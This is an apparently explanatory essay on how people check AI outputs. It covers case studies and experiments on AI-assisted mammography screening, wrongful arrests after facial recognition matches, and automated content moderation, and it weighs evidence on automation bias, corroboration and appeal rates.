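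### Mammograms that the AI calls normal

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives some direct evidence on such cases. The German study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists, who chose for each examination whether to use software with AI. The software tagged more than half of all examinations as "normal". If a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted them to look again.

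After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. The safety net contributed a good part of the increase. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of its 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, so they were clearly not approving everything, although only longer follow-up can show how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

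Radiologists who could see the AI's output found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations it tagged as normal, or about 13 per 100,000. In the group without AI, the software also tagged examinations, but radiologists did not see the tags. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 tagged as normal, or about 23 per 100,000. At that rate, the first group would have found about 16 more cancers, far fewer than the 204 from the safety net.

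Radiologists read tagged examinations in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. This difference doesn't establish that the tag made them skim. The comparison is based on 45 cancers, and the groups were not alike because some radiologists liked to read the "normal" examinations with the AI software and then switch to other software for the rest. Easy cases also take less time with or without a tag, and Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure reading times in the group without AI.

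The referral figures, however, suggest that radiologists kept examining the images. When they found something suspicious, they sent the case to a meeting with colleagues. They did this for 5.2% of the tagged examinations when they could see the tag and 5.1% when they couldn't. Radiologists who had stopped examining the images would presumably have referred fewer. Those who could see the tag may have referred the wrong cases, or the women in that group may have had fewer detectable cancers.

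The radiologists' review of these examinations found only 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, the increase in detection over standard screening would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%. Nobody yet knew how many other cancers the AI and the radiologists had both missed.

### When experts overrule a correct AI

Experts with the image in front of them can also reject the AI when it is right. In the UK, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested AI as a replacement for one of the two people who read each mammogram. The researchers used past mammograms from 45,602 women and had 22 readers, working in pairs, settle the cases that needed a final decision. The women's records covered the following 39 months, so the researchers could see which women had cancers that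 screening had originally missed.

The pairs were good at removing false alarms, and their review raised specificity in the AI arm from 88.2% to 96.8%. But they also dismissed many of the early detections that made the AI attractive. The AI or the first human reader had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, and only 8.8% were still flagged after review. In total, the pairs overruled the AI on 93 women it had correctly flagged. The original screening had caught 13 of those cancers, and the other 80 were found later, between screening rounds or at the next one.

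This is under-reliance by the usual definition, but it isn't necessarily poor checking. The researchers could compare the AI's marks with the true location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and for 36 of them the AI had not marked the right place. If a pair inspected the marked area, found nothing wrong and cleared a woman who had cancer elsewhere, they had checked the AI's conclusion against the evidence it pointed to and correctly judged that the evidence didn't support it.

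For another 24 women, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the readers still rejected the mark. Some of these cancers may have been too faint at that stage for anyone to recognise from the image. If an AI can detect signs of disease that experts can't see, showing the experts the image doesn't let them verify its conclusion, however carefully they look.

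## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

Police officers who use facial recognition software can see the evidence for a match, which is a picture of the person they are looking for and a picture of the person the software found. They can also check the match against other evidence, such as an alibi or a fingerprint. American police have still arrested the wrong person after a facial recognition search more than a dozen times, according to the ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group. In some of these cases, nobody looked at the evidence that would have exposed the mistake, while in others someone compared the faces in detail and wrongly concluded that they matched.

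### How a search works

An officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, often from a security camera. The software compares it with a database of known faces, such as mug shots, and returns a list of the most similar ones. It often ranks these candidates and gives each a similarity score. A person then decides which candidate, if any, is the person in the probe image.

After a carjacking in Detroit in 2023, a facial recognition search returned 73 candidates, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). An investigator narrowed them down to Porcha Woodruff, who had nothing to do with the crime. An analyst reviewed the choice, and a manager confirmed it.

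The software can produce a list of candidates even if the right person isn't in the database. If the database holds only arrest photos and the culprit has never been arrested, every candidate is innocent, but one of them is still ranked first. A bigger database is more likely to contain the culprit, but also a stranger who looks very much like them.

Many police departments therefore require officers to treat a match as only a lead and to corroborate it before they arrest anyone. Clearview AI, a leading vendor, gives its police customers a similar notice. Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* reports that an Ohio court cited that notice when it suppressed evidence in a murder case. The rule makes sense only if the corroboration is independent, meaning that it neither came from the software nor was selected because of its output.

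### Arrests with no other evidence

Many departments have broken this rule. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) identified 75 departments that use facial recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, and 23 of those departments kept enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

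This figure counts departments, so a department with one uncorroborated arrest counts the same as one with dozens. The 23 weren't a random sample, and departments that keep good records may be more careful than most. Not all the people they arrested were innocent. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested people in four cases without independent corroboration. One person had pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open when the article appeared.

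The records are still strong evidence that access to the photos does not guarantee that officers will check the match. The officers had both photos, and most of the departments also had a policy that officers should look further. Some departments replied that an officer can judge whether two photos show the same person. The prosecutor in Florence said he trusted officers to use their "common sense". Experiments on face matching, discussed below, suggest that this trust is misplaced.

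### Evidence that nobody used

The Washington Post counted eight people whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Courts or prosecutors eventually dismissed every case. In each one, police had failed to find independent evidence linking the person to the crime, though how they failed varied.

Jason Vernau's case is unusual because the software correctly identified him as the man in a bank's video. Miami police were looking for someone who had cashed a fraudulent cheque for $36,000, but a bank investigator had sent them the wrong clip. It showed Vernau, who was there to cash a legitimate cheque for $1,500. Comparing the two faces, however carefully, would only have made officers more confident that they had the right man. According to his lawyer, they never checked the time of the transaction or his bank accounts, and he spent three days in jail.

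An AI's output can therefore be correct while the conclusion people draw from it is false. The software identified the person in the picture, but the police needed to know who had committed the fraud, and the evidence on that was in the bank's records.

Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery in 2019 after a facial recognition match, although they already had better evidence. DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another potential suspect, according to documents from his lawsuit. The town settled for $300,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The published account doesn't establish whether the officers overlooked the forensic results, misunderstood them or decided that the match outweighed them. Better access to the photographs wouldn't have helped in any of these situations.

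### A trained examiner who looked closely

The case of Robert Williams is harder to blame on carelessness. After someone stole watches from an expensive shop in Detroit, Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan, went through hundreds of candidates that the software had returned and chose Williams. In a deposition, she explained her choice in detail, mentioning his "facial hair growth pattern", his lips and the thickness of his cheeks.

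Coulson opened the evidence, examined it and could point to the features that persuaded her, but she did not recognise the error. A reviewer who must explain a decision can usually find something to mention, and two similar faces share many features. Her explanation was therefore good evidence that she had looked, but it gave little reason to believe her conclusion.

The Michigan State Police told The Washington Post that it relies on investigators to corroborate its leads. This division of labour can weaken both checks, because an examiner may accept a doubtful match expecting detectives to test it, and the detectives may trust the match because a trained examiner approved it.

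### Witnesses who confirm the match

Officers often try to corroborate a match by showing the person's photo to a witness. This produced the only evidence against Christopher Gatlin. Two men had beaten a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis, and the best picture of one attacker showed him in a hood and a surgical mask. The software's manual required high-quality images, but detectives ran the search anyway and settled on Gatlin, one of several people it returned.

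Eight months after the attack, officers showed the guard, Michael Feldman, six photos. Feldman had a brain injury and told them he remembered very little. He first put Gatlin's photo on the discard pile and pointed to another man. When the officers didn't immediately accept that choice, he brought Gatlin's photo back and said he wasn't sure. A detective encouraged him to imagine both men in a stocking cap. Feldman then picked Gatlin, and the detective said "Okay!" and had him sign the photo.

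The formal complaint said that Gatlin "has been identified", but not how. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release. An officer's body camera had recorded the whole session, and a police report that went to both prosecutors and defence lawyers mentioned the recording. But the prosecutor's office says its lawyer learned of the recording only months later, when an officer mentioned it in a deposition. When a judge watched the video at a hearing in 2024, he immediately ruled that the identification could not be used, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

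The judge's reaction supports the weak form of the assumption, that access to the raw evidence makes checking more likely. Nobody could tell from the written complaint that the officers had steered the witness. The video made it obvious to the judge, but the judge already had the question in mind while watching, and a defence lawyer was challenging the identification.

Even a perfectly run line-up may add little evidence after a facial recognition search, because the software has picked someone who resembles the culprit. Suppose a witness picks the culprit's photo 60% of the time. The witness might pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police suspected that person for a reason unrelated to appearance, such as owning the same model of car, but 50% of the time if the software found them as a lookalike.

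With these invented rates, if police were 50% sure of their suspect beforehand, the witness's choice should make them 86% sure in the first situation and only 55% sure in the second. "Of course they're going to pick him," the psychologist Gary Wells told The Washington Post. The witness's choice largely repeats what the software has already found, even though it feels like a second piece of evidence.

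Woodruff's arrest followed this pattern, though there were no reports that anyone steered the witness. The carjacking victim, who had spent hours with the female suspect, picked an eight-year-old photo of Woodruff from a set of six and said he was sure.

### Recognising the error and being unable to act

After the line-up but before the arrest, the detective in that case, LaShauntia Oliver, read Woodruff's criminal record, which listed a tattoo on the upper right arm. She had seen no tattoo on the woman in the surveillance video. The tattoo might have been small, faded or out of view, and someone who already believed the match could easily have accepted one of those explanations, although the opinion doesn't establish that Oliver did.

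When Oliver saw Woodruff in custody, she realised immediately that police had the wrong person, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not. By her own account, she called her superior, who told her not to press Woodruff too much in the interview. She said that releasing Woodruff was "above" her because there was a valid warrant. She tried and failed to reach the prosecutor, then told the magistrate, who replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant.

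Woodruff left the detention centre on bond that evening and went to hospital with contractions. The charges remained for another 19 days. Oliver recognised the mistake at a glance, but by then several people had approved the match and the warrant, and she couldn't undo it by herself. Checking the match before the arrest would have been much more useful, and Woodruff's lawyers argued that a 15-minute drive to her house would have been enough.

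In several of these cases, people helping the accused did the checking that police had not. Gatlin's public defender researched how the software worked and challenged the line-up. In Maryland, police had pressured a probation officer into identifying Alonzo Sawyer. Sawyer got out of jail after his wife drove 90 miles to confront the probation officer, who then retracted his statement. The cost-benefit account predicts this pattern. A wrongful arrest harms the suspect far more than the police officer, so the suspect's side has more reason to spend time looking for the error.

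### Arrests in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman in Tennessee, for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. The culprit had used a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars. According to charging documents cited in FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, Fargo authorities used facial recognition to identify Lipps as the person in the surveillance videos.

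Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota. Her lawyer found bank records that showed her buying things in Tennessee when the crimes took place (Gall, 2026, *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error*). She spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail before police moved her to North Dakota. Police took eight months from her arrest to admit what had gone wrong in the investigation, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026).

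As in Vernau's case, the decisive evidence was in bank records. They were evidence of where Lipps was, so they would have been useful whether or not she looked like the woman in the video.

In Florida, a man named Dillon told police that he had been more than 300 miles away when someone tried to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Police used the match as their key evidence against his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. If that is accurate, they had the logic backwards: the alibi gave them a way to test the match, and they used the match to dismiss the alibi. Dillon was later cleared. (CBS News gives his first name as Richard and the year of his arrest as 2023, while ACLU of Georgia lists a Robert whom police arrested in August 2024.)

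Dillon is suing, and the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the false match also tainted a photo line-up that police used to get the warrant. This is one side's account, but if it is right, police made the same mistake as in Woodruff's case by treating a witness's reaction to a lookalike as separate evidence.

Another Florida case became public in September 2026. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops*, describes how an innocent 38-year-old father lost his freedom and $45,000 because Jacksonville sheriff's officers botched an investigation. A court order also separated him from his daughter for a time.

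### Would a closer look at the faces have helped?

Officers who rely on their own comparison of the photos may overestimate how well they can match faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists that real software had produced from a database of more than a million Australian passport photos. Each list showed a target face and eight candidates, but only half the lists included a match, which was an older photo of the same person.

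In the first experiment, 36 students were right on only 45% of the lists for adult faces, and they did worse with teenagers and children. They had no time limit but spent an average of about ten seconds on each list.

The second experiment included people who do this for a living, and gave everyone 18 seconds per list:

| Group | Number of people | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
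| Passport officers who check such lists among other duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers had an average of eight years in the job but did no better than people with no experience. Rejecting every candidate without looking would have been right 50% of the time, since half the lists contained no match. It would have missed every real match without accusing any innocent people.

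The specialists did much better, mainly because they chose the wrong face less often. They missed true matches about as often as everyone else. White and colleagues tested only seven specialists and couldn't tell whether training, feedback from coworkers or natural ability explained their advantage. Years in the job made no difference within either group of staff.

Police have some advantages over the people in this test. Detectives can take as long as they like, and software has improved since 2015. But most surveillance images are much less clear than passport photos, and better software may also find more convincing lookalikes when the culprit isn't in the database. The adults' old photos in the test were nearly ten years old on average, which made true matches harder to spot but doesn't explain why people wrongly matched so many strangers.

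Most police users are probably closer to the first two groups than to the specialists. A US government report found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training in it (cited in Stewart and Kukucka, 2025, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*).

### How the software's answer changes the comparison

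These errors occurred without any verdict or score on screen. Showing a verdict seems to make matters somewhat worse. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers a paper survey with 12 difficult pairs of faces and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw no label. Others saw each pair labelled as the same person or different people, with the judgement attributed to a computer or to another person. Each pair was sometimes labelled "same" and sometimes "different", so the labels did not indicate the right answer.

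| What volunteers were told | Said "same person" when it was | Said "same person" when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The label changed how willing people were to call two faces a match, but not, to a significant degree, how well they could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels changed how much similarity people required for a match, rather than distracting them from the faces, as an earlier experiment had suggested. Benk and Miller found much the same with AI recommendations about word puzzles.

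These figures can also be used to estimate how much an officer's agreement should raise confidence in a match. If the software's candidate has a 50% chance of being the right person, that chance rises to about 79% when an officer who has seen no verdict says the faces match. It rises to about 74% when the officer says so after reading that the software called them the same person. Even without the bias, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that the candidate is the wrong person. Most of the false matches in the experiment happened because the faces were hard to compare, so hiding the software's verdict would prevent only some of them.

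The labels had the same effect whether they came from a computer or a person, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgment. So a colleague who reviews a match after hearing the first officer's opinion may be biased in the same way. The Detroit analyst and manager who approved the choice of Woodruff may have known what the investigator had concluded. If so, their agreement was weaker evidence than two independent opinions would have been.

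Stewart and Kukucka tested similarity scores instead of verdicts, and their results are more mixed than their title suggests. They asked 149 people to compare a picture of a real suspect with three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, the candidates had scores of 98, 90 and 84, which were presented as the software's but assigned at random. In the other, each candidate came with a random biographical detail. People could also answer that none of the three was the culprit.

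| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating, from 1 to 7 | Share of those who picked someone |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convicted of similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison when the crime occurred | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the military | 3.14 | 22.6% |

People rated a face as more similar when it had a higher score, but were no more likely to identify that person as the culprit. Only 110 people picked anyone, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Even the lowest score was 84, which participants may have taken as an endorsement. Three quarters of the participants picked one of the three innocent men.

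The biographies clearly affected whom people accused. About half of those who picked someone chose the man with similar convictions. The effects of scores and biographies aren't directly comparable because the first task used white faces, the second used Black faces, and most participants were white.

Twenty-two participants picked the man who was in prison when the crime occurred, even though that fact was on the screen next to his face. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that inattentive participants noticed the prison sentence but not its dates, and so took it as a sign of guilt. Detectives might read more carefully, since the participants were paid volunteers and most did badly on a later test of what they had seen.

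Rankings can influence experts too. Dror and colleagues (2012) shuffled the results of fingerprint database searches before giving them to professional examiners. As Stewart and Kukucka recount, the examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. Unlike in the experiment by Howard and colleagues, the computer's output affected where people put their attention. An examiner with a long list has to decide which candidates to look at closely, and can use the ranking to choose.

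The experiments suggest that specialists who compared the faces carefully would prevent some wrongful arrests, and that ordinary officers who did the same would prevent fewer. They don't measure how much searching for other evidence would help. But checking an alibi or a bank record doesn't require anyone to tell two similar faces apart, which people do poorly.

### Detroit's settlement and the ruling in Osorio v. Kilmer

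In a settlement with Williams announced in June 2024, Detroit paid $300,000 and agreed that officers must collect independent evidence about anyone the software identifies before they seek an arrest warrant. The city's policy now also forbids officers from seeking a warrant based only on a match and a line-up, according to the opinion in Woodruff's case. Under that policy, officers would have needed more than the victim's choice of Woodruff's photo to seek a warrant for her arrest.

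The new rule depends on officers recognising which evidence is independent. If the database consists of mug shots, an arrest record does little to separate the culprit from the other candidates, because everyone in the database has been arrested at least once. A criminal record can still feel like corroboration to an officer, and Oliver read Woodruff's before she requested the warrant.

Woodruff lost her lawsuit in August 2025. The judge found the arrest "troubling" but ruled that Woodruff had not shown that Oliver lacked probable cause. Woodruff had argued that Oliver should have investigated further, but cited no applicable law requiring it. The ACLU argued that the search had tainted the line-up. The judge called its arguments about facial recognition compelling, but did not rule on them because Woodruff had declined to adopt them.

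In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky took a firmer line on matches with no corroboration. Ryan Kilmer was a detective in Florence, where the Washington Post had found four uncorroborated cases. In 2024 he arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud, but prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. In Osorio v. Kilmer, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports.

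This is an early ruling, and the case has not gone to trial. Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied solely on the match without verifying it, although the department's policy allowed matches only as leads. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The judge also found that, at this stage, Kilmer does not have qualified immunity, a defence that protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right.

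Under the two rulings, an uncorroborated match may not justify an arrest, but neither judge decided whether a line-up built around the match is enough to corroborate it. If courts accept such line-ups as corroboration, a department could comply with the Kentucky ruling and still make an arrest like Woodruff's.

The Kentucky ruling could still change what officers do before an arrest. An officer who might have to defend a lawsuit personally has more reason to check a match. The judge also saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. This suggests that the raw evidence could also be useful to the person deciding whether to approve a warrant. If requests had to include the probe image, the candidate list and an account of how officers chose from it, that person could at least check the identification.

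### Matches that officers reject

Wrongful arrests show that checks can fail, but not how often they do. When an officer compares the photographs and rejects a false match, nobody sues and no reporter writes about it. Eight wrongful arrests could mean that police caught 2 of 10 false matches (20%) or 9,992 of 10,000 (more than 99.9%).

Nobody knows how many false matches there have been, and the number of wrongful arrests is uncertain. According to The Washington Post, few departments keep records of their searches, and only seven states explicitly require police or prosecutors to disclose them. A person who can't prove an alibi, or who pleads guilty to get out of jail, may never be counted among the wrongly accused. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent people with good lawyers or unusually clear proof of innocence.

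The cases also can't show how much the software contributed. Detectives steered witnesses and ignored alibis long before facial recognition existed. To find out whether a match makes these mistakes more likely, researchers would need to compare similar investigations with and without one.

Seven of the eight wrongly arrested people in the Washington Post's count were Black. In federal tests in 2019, some software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. An officer who judges the software by its average accuracy could therefore badly underestimate the chance of an error for a particular suspect. But without knowing whom police search for and whose photos are in the databases, it isn't possible to say how much of the imbalance in arrests comes from the software.

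Researchers could answer some of these questions with a log of every search, the candidates it returned, the officer's decision and what later evidence showed. Lawsuits rarely provide this information. Even after two years of litigation, the court in Woodruff's case had no evidence of how the investigator had narrowed 73 candidates down to her.

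## Content moderation: short evidence, many decisions

Content moderators decide whether posts on an online platform break its rules. The evidence is often a sentence or two, or a single picture, and it is on the screen from the start. So when a moderator upholds a wrong flag, the cause is more likely to be lack of time, missing context, unclear rules, or deference to the software than evidence that was too long to read or too hard to find.

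Programs called classifiers scan posts and decide which to leave up, take down or send to a person, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). (Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Board to review some of its hardest decisions.) The share sent to people varies. X automatically handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech, according to its 2024 transparency report, cited in *HateBuffer* (2025).

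Flags for hate speech are often wrong. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) looked at the 0.5% of tweets that a classifier scored as most hateful. On average, 38% of them were merely offensive, with profane or aggressive language that didn't target a protected group. With so many errors, checking the flags should be worthwhile, but moderators' time is scarce. The same study estimated that preventing most exposure to hateful tweets would take about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic.

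### Professional moderators and wrong explanations

The best experiment on professionals found no sign that an AI's explanations misled them. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, had 25 Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts each. Each moderator saw 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with a general description of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the offending words highlighted and labelled. The researchers wrote the explanations to imitate a fairly accurate AI. For one post in ten, the explanation was wrong because the post broke no rule. Another one in ten broke a rule, but not for the reason given.

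The moderators took an average of 18 seconds per post, or about 200 posts an hour. Without explanations, the fastest averaged under seven seconds and the slowest 45. Highlighting saved 1.34 seconds per post (7.4%), while the general descriptions saved no time.

Without explanations, individual moderators' accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, even on posts that broke no rule, where over-reliance would have shown up. In the Google DeepMind experiment, by contrast, crowdworkers who saw an AI's wrong verdicts and reasoning did worse than unaided people.

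One reason may be that the posts were short. One harmless post quoted an insult to women and then told whoever had said it to shut up. The explanation highlighted only the insult, but a moderator had to read just two more words to see the mistake. Most moderators (80%) also said they looked at the general descriptions only when in doubt, and another 12% said they ignored them. With highlighting, 60% said they used the explanations consistently but stressed that they still had to read the post for context.

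The experiment can't show whether a flag by itself makes moderators more likely to find a violation. Nine in ten posts broke the rules in every condition, so even moderators who saw no explanation had reason to expect a violation. Errors are also hard to define, because the correct answers came mainly from crowdworkers' labels, whereas platforms treat professional moderators' decisions as the standard.

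### What a flag does on Wikipedia

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020), a study of 23 language editions of Wikipedia, comes closer to isolating the effect of a flag. Wikipedia volunteers review each other's edits and can revert (undo) any they consider damaging. A classifier scores each edit, and the site highlights those above certain thresholds. The study compared edits just below and just above each threshold. These edits were almost equally suspicious, so a sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is probably due to the flag.

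| Flag | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | about 6% | about 17% |
| "Likely damaging" | about 25% | about 47% |
| "Very likely damaging" | about 73% | about 80% |

Anyone could open any of these edits, flagged or not, so access to the evidence was the same on both sides of each threshold. The flag tripled the revert rate at the lowest one. (The highest threshold is less informative, because on some editions bots revert those edits automatically.)

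The flag may have drawn volunteers' attention to bad edits they would otherwise have missed, or volunteers may have deferred to the software, reverting edits because it had flagged them. The pattern of reverts favours the first explanation. Volunteers already scrutinised edits by people without accounts, and the lowest flag raised the revert rate for those edits only from 13.5% to 19.2%. For edits by people with accounts, which attracted less suspicion, the rate rose from 4.6% to 14.3%.

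If volunteers were approving wrong flags, other editors should also have undone more of their reverts. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found no such increase. Among reverts of edits by people without accounts, the share that a third editor undid fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.1% to 2.8%. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a wrong revert counts only if someone else notices and reverses it.

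### Better displays and selective trust

In an experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues on reporting illegal posts, some crowdworkers saw a single AI recommendation and others saw arguments for and against several legal provisions. When the AI's advice was wrong, 74% of those who saw the arguments chose the correct provision, compared with 46% of those who saw a single recommendation. When the advice was right, the figures were 82.0% and 86.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. If these rates are accurate, showing the arguments produces more correct choices overall whenever the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time.

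Plausible mistakes misled people most. People rejected an irrelevant provision much more easily than one close to the correct one. The better display didn't improve people's written reasons, and it raised the median decision time from 204 seconds with a single recommendation to 236. Both are more than ten times as long as the Snapchat moderators spent on a post, though this task involved more than a yes-or-no judgment.

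People can also decide in advance when to trust a classifier, instead of checking every post. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested this with 240 crowdworkers in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. Participants searched for a word, read comments that contained it, and could make it a rule. Most also saw the classifier's verdicts, and under their rules the system would report a comment only if it contained a chosen word and the classifier called it toxic. A control group's rules reported every comment containing a chosen word.

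Success meant precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic. Rules combined with the classifier were more precise than the classifier alone, both on Wikipedia comments like those it had trained on and on unfamiliar comments from Reddit. They were more precise than the simpler rules only on Wikipedia. A list of the words the classifier relied on most made people's sets of rules less precise on Reddit. The list included a common swear word that Reddit users often use in harmless comments.

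This approach lets people examine evidence at their own pace instead of spending seconds on each post. But nobody checks the individual comments the rules cover, and the system misses toxic comments outside them. The approach also depends on people noticing where the classifier fails. Some moderators do notice. When Lai and colleagues tried a version of their classifier on a Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

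The evidence on moderators is much thinner than the evidence on radiologists. The Snapchat experiment included 25 professionals, and the other studies used crowdworkers or observed volunteers. None compares professionals' decisions on wrongly flagged posts with and without the flag, as the mammography studies did with marks on scans. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderators relied too much on algorithmic suggestions, but the Snapchat results suggest this isn't inevitable.

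### Two reviewers and the same mistake

In August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture on Facebook of a wampum belt, a traditional work of woven shells. The belt depicted the abuse of Indigenous children at residential schools. Its title, "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man", quoted a historical slogan for forcing those children to assimilate. The artist wrote that the post's "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

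One of Meta's classifiers flagged the post as possible hate speech, with low confidence. Another predicted that many people would see it, so the system sent it to a human reviewer, who removed it. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer also judged it to be hate speech. Meta admitted the mistake only after the Oversight Board took up the case, which the Board describes in *Wampum belt*.

The reviewers had what they needed on the screen. Meta told the Board that reviewers didn't have to know the history, because the artist had stated the purpose of the post. The second reviewer can't have deferred to the first, since Meta didn't tell reviewers that a case was an appeal or what the earlier decision had been. Unclear rules are a more plausible cause. Meta's internal guidance told moderators to lean towards removal when the intent behind hateful words was unclear, and gave them little help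 recognising posts that quote such words to condemn them. The Board also worried that reviewers lacked time and training.

Nobody can tell which of these mattered most, because the reviewers didn't record their reasons. Meta explains in *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork* that it doesn't usually ask reviewers to note why a post is acceptable, because this would take time and they would review fewer posts.

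### When the context is somewhere else

Flagged content doesn't always include the context needed to judge it. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, identified only as Mark, noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen and took photos to track the problem. A nurse asked for pictures so a doctor could review them before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse, as Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported in *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022). Google disabled Mark's account, so he lost his emails, contacts, photos and phone plan, and the police opened an investigation, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics*.

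Google's human review didn't correct the error, according to EFF, a digital rights group. A reviewer could see what was in the photos, but not the family's dealings with the doctor, which explained why the photos were taken. Looking at the photos for longer might not have helped, just as comparing faces more carefully wouldn't have cleared Jason Vernau in the Miami bank case.

The police quickly cleared Mark. He then sent Google a document showing that they had found "no crime committed", but Google still refused to restore his account. By then Google had the missing context, so the remaining failure was that it didn't act on it.

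Users are often the only people who can supply context, but it is hard to get from them in a useful form. In 2018, Meta let people write comments when they appealed for a second time. Only 2% of what they wrote supported overturning the decision, and reviewers couldn't always verify the relevant information. Many comments just expressed anger or disagreement with the rules. In a 2020 experiment, Meta gave people a menu of reasons as well as a text box, and the results suggested that this information could change some decisions.

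### Why reversal rates say little about checking

Platforms publish far more data on appeals than police departments do on facial recognition. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can appeal to the platform and then to an independent dispute body. Over two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, independent bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

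In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, disagreed with platforms in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. The errors included failures to remove posts as well as excessive removals. The centre overturned 70% of 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech (Euronews, 2026).

These numbers show that platforms make many mistakes, but they don't measure how well moderators check flags. They combine decisions by people and software, and they cover only appealed cases. Suppose moderators uphold 10,000 removals, of which 1,000 are wrong. If half of the wrongly treated users appeal and 5% of the others do, there will be 950 appeals. A perfect second reviewer would reverse 500 of them, or 53%, although only 10% of the removals were wrong.

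Now suppose the second reviewer defers to the first and catches only 100 of those 500 errors. The reversal rate falls to 11%, which makes the moderators look much better even though they did the same work. Hiding the first decision, as Meta did in the wampum case, prevents this deference. It doesn't help when both reviewers share a misunderstanding, and the artist's failed appeal would have lowered the reversal rate.

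Sometimes no person reviews an appeal. Meta automatically closed an appeal about a Holocaust denial meme under rules it had introduced during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Engadget's *Meta’s Oversight Board raises concerns over automated moderation of hate speech*. Overturn rates from independent appeals bodies, meanwhile, can overstate how often reviewers disagreed with the platform. According to RTÉ, Appeals Centre Europe had overturned more than three quarters of the decisions it ruled on by its first report, but about two thirds of those reversals were default rulings. Only about a quarter of all its rulings came from reviewing the content and disagreeing with the platform.

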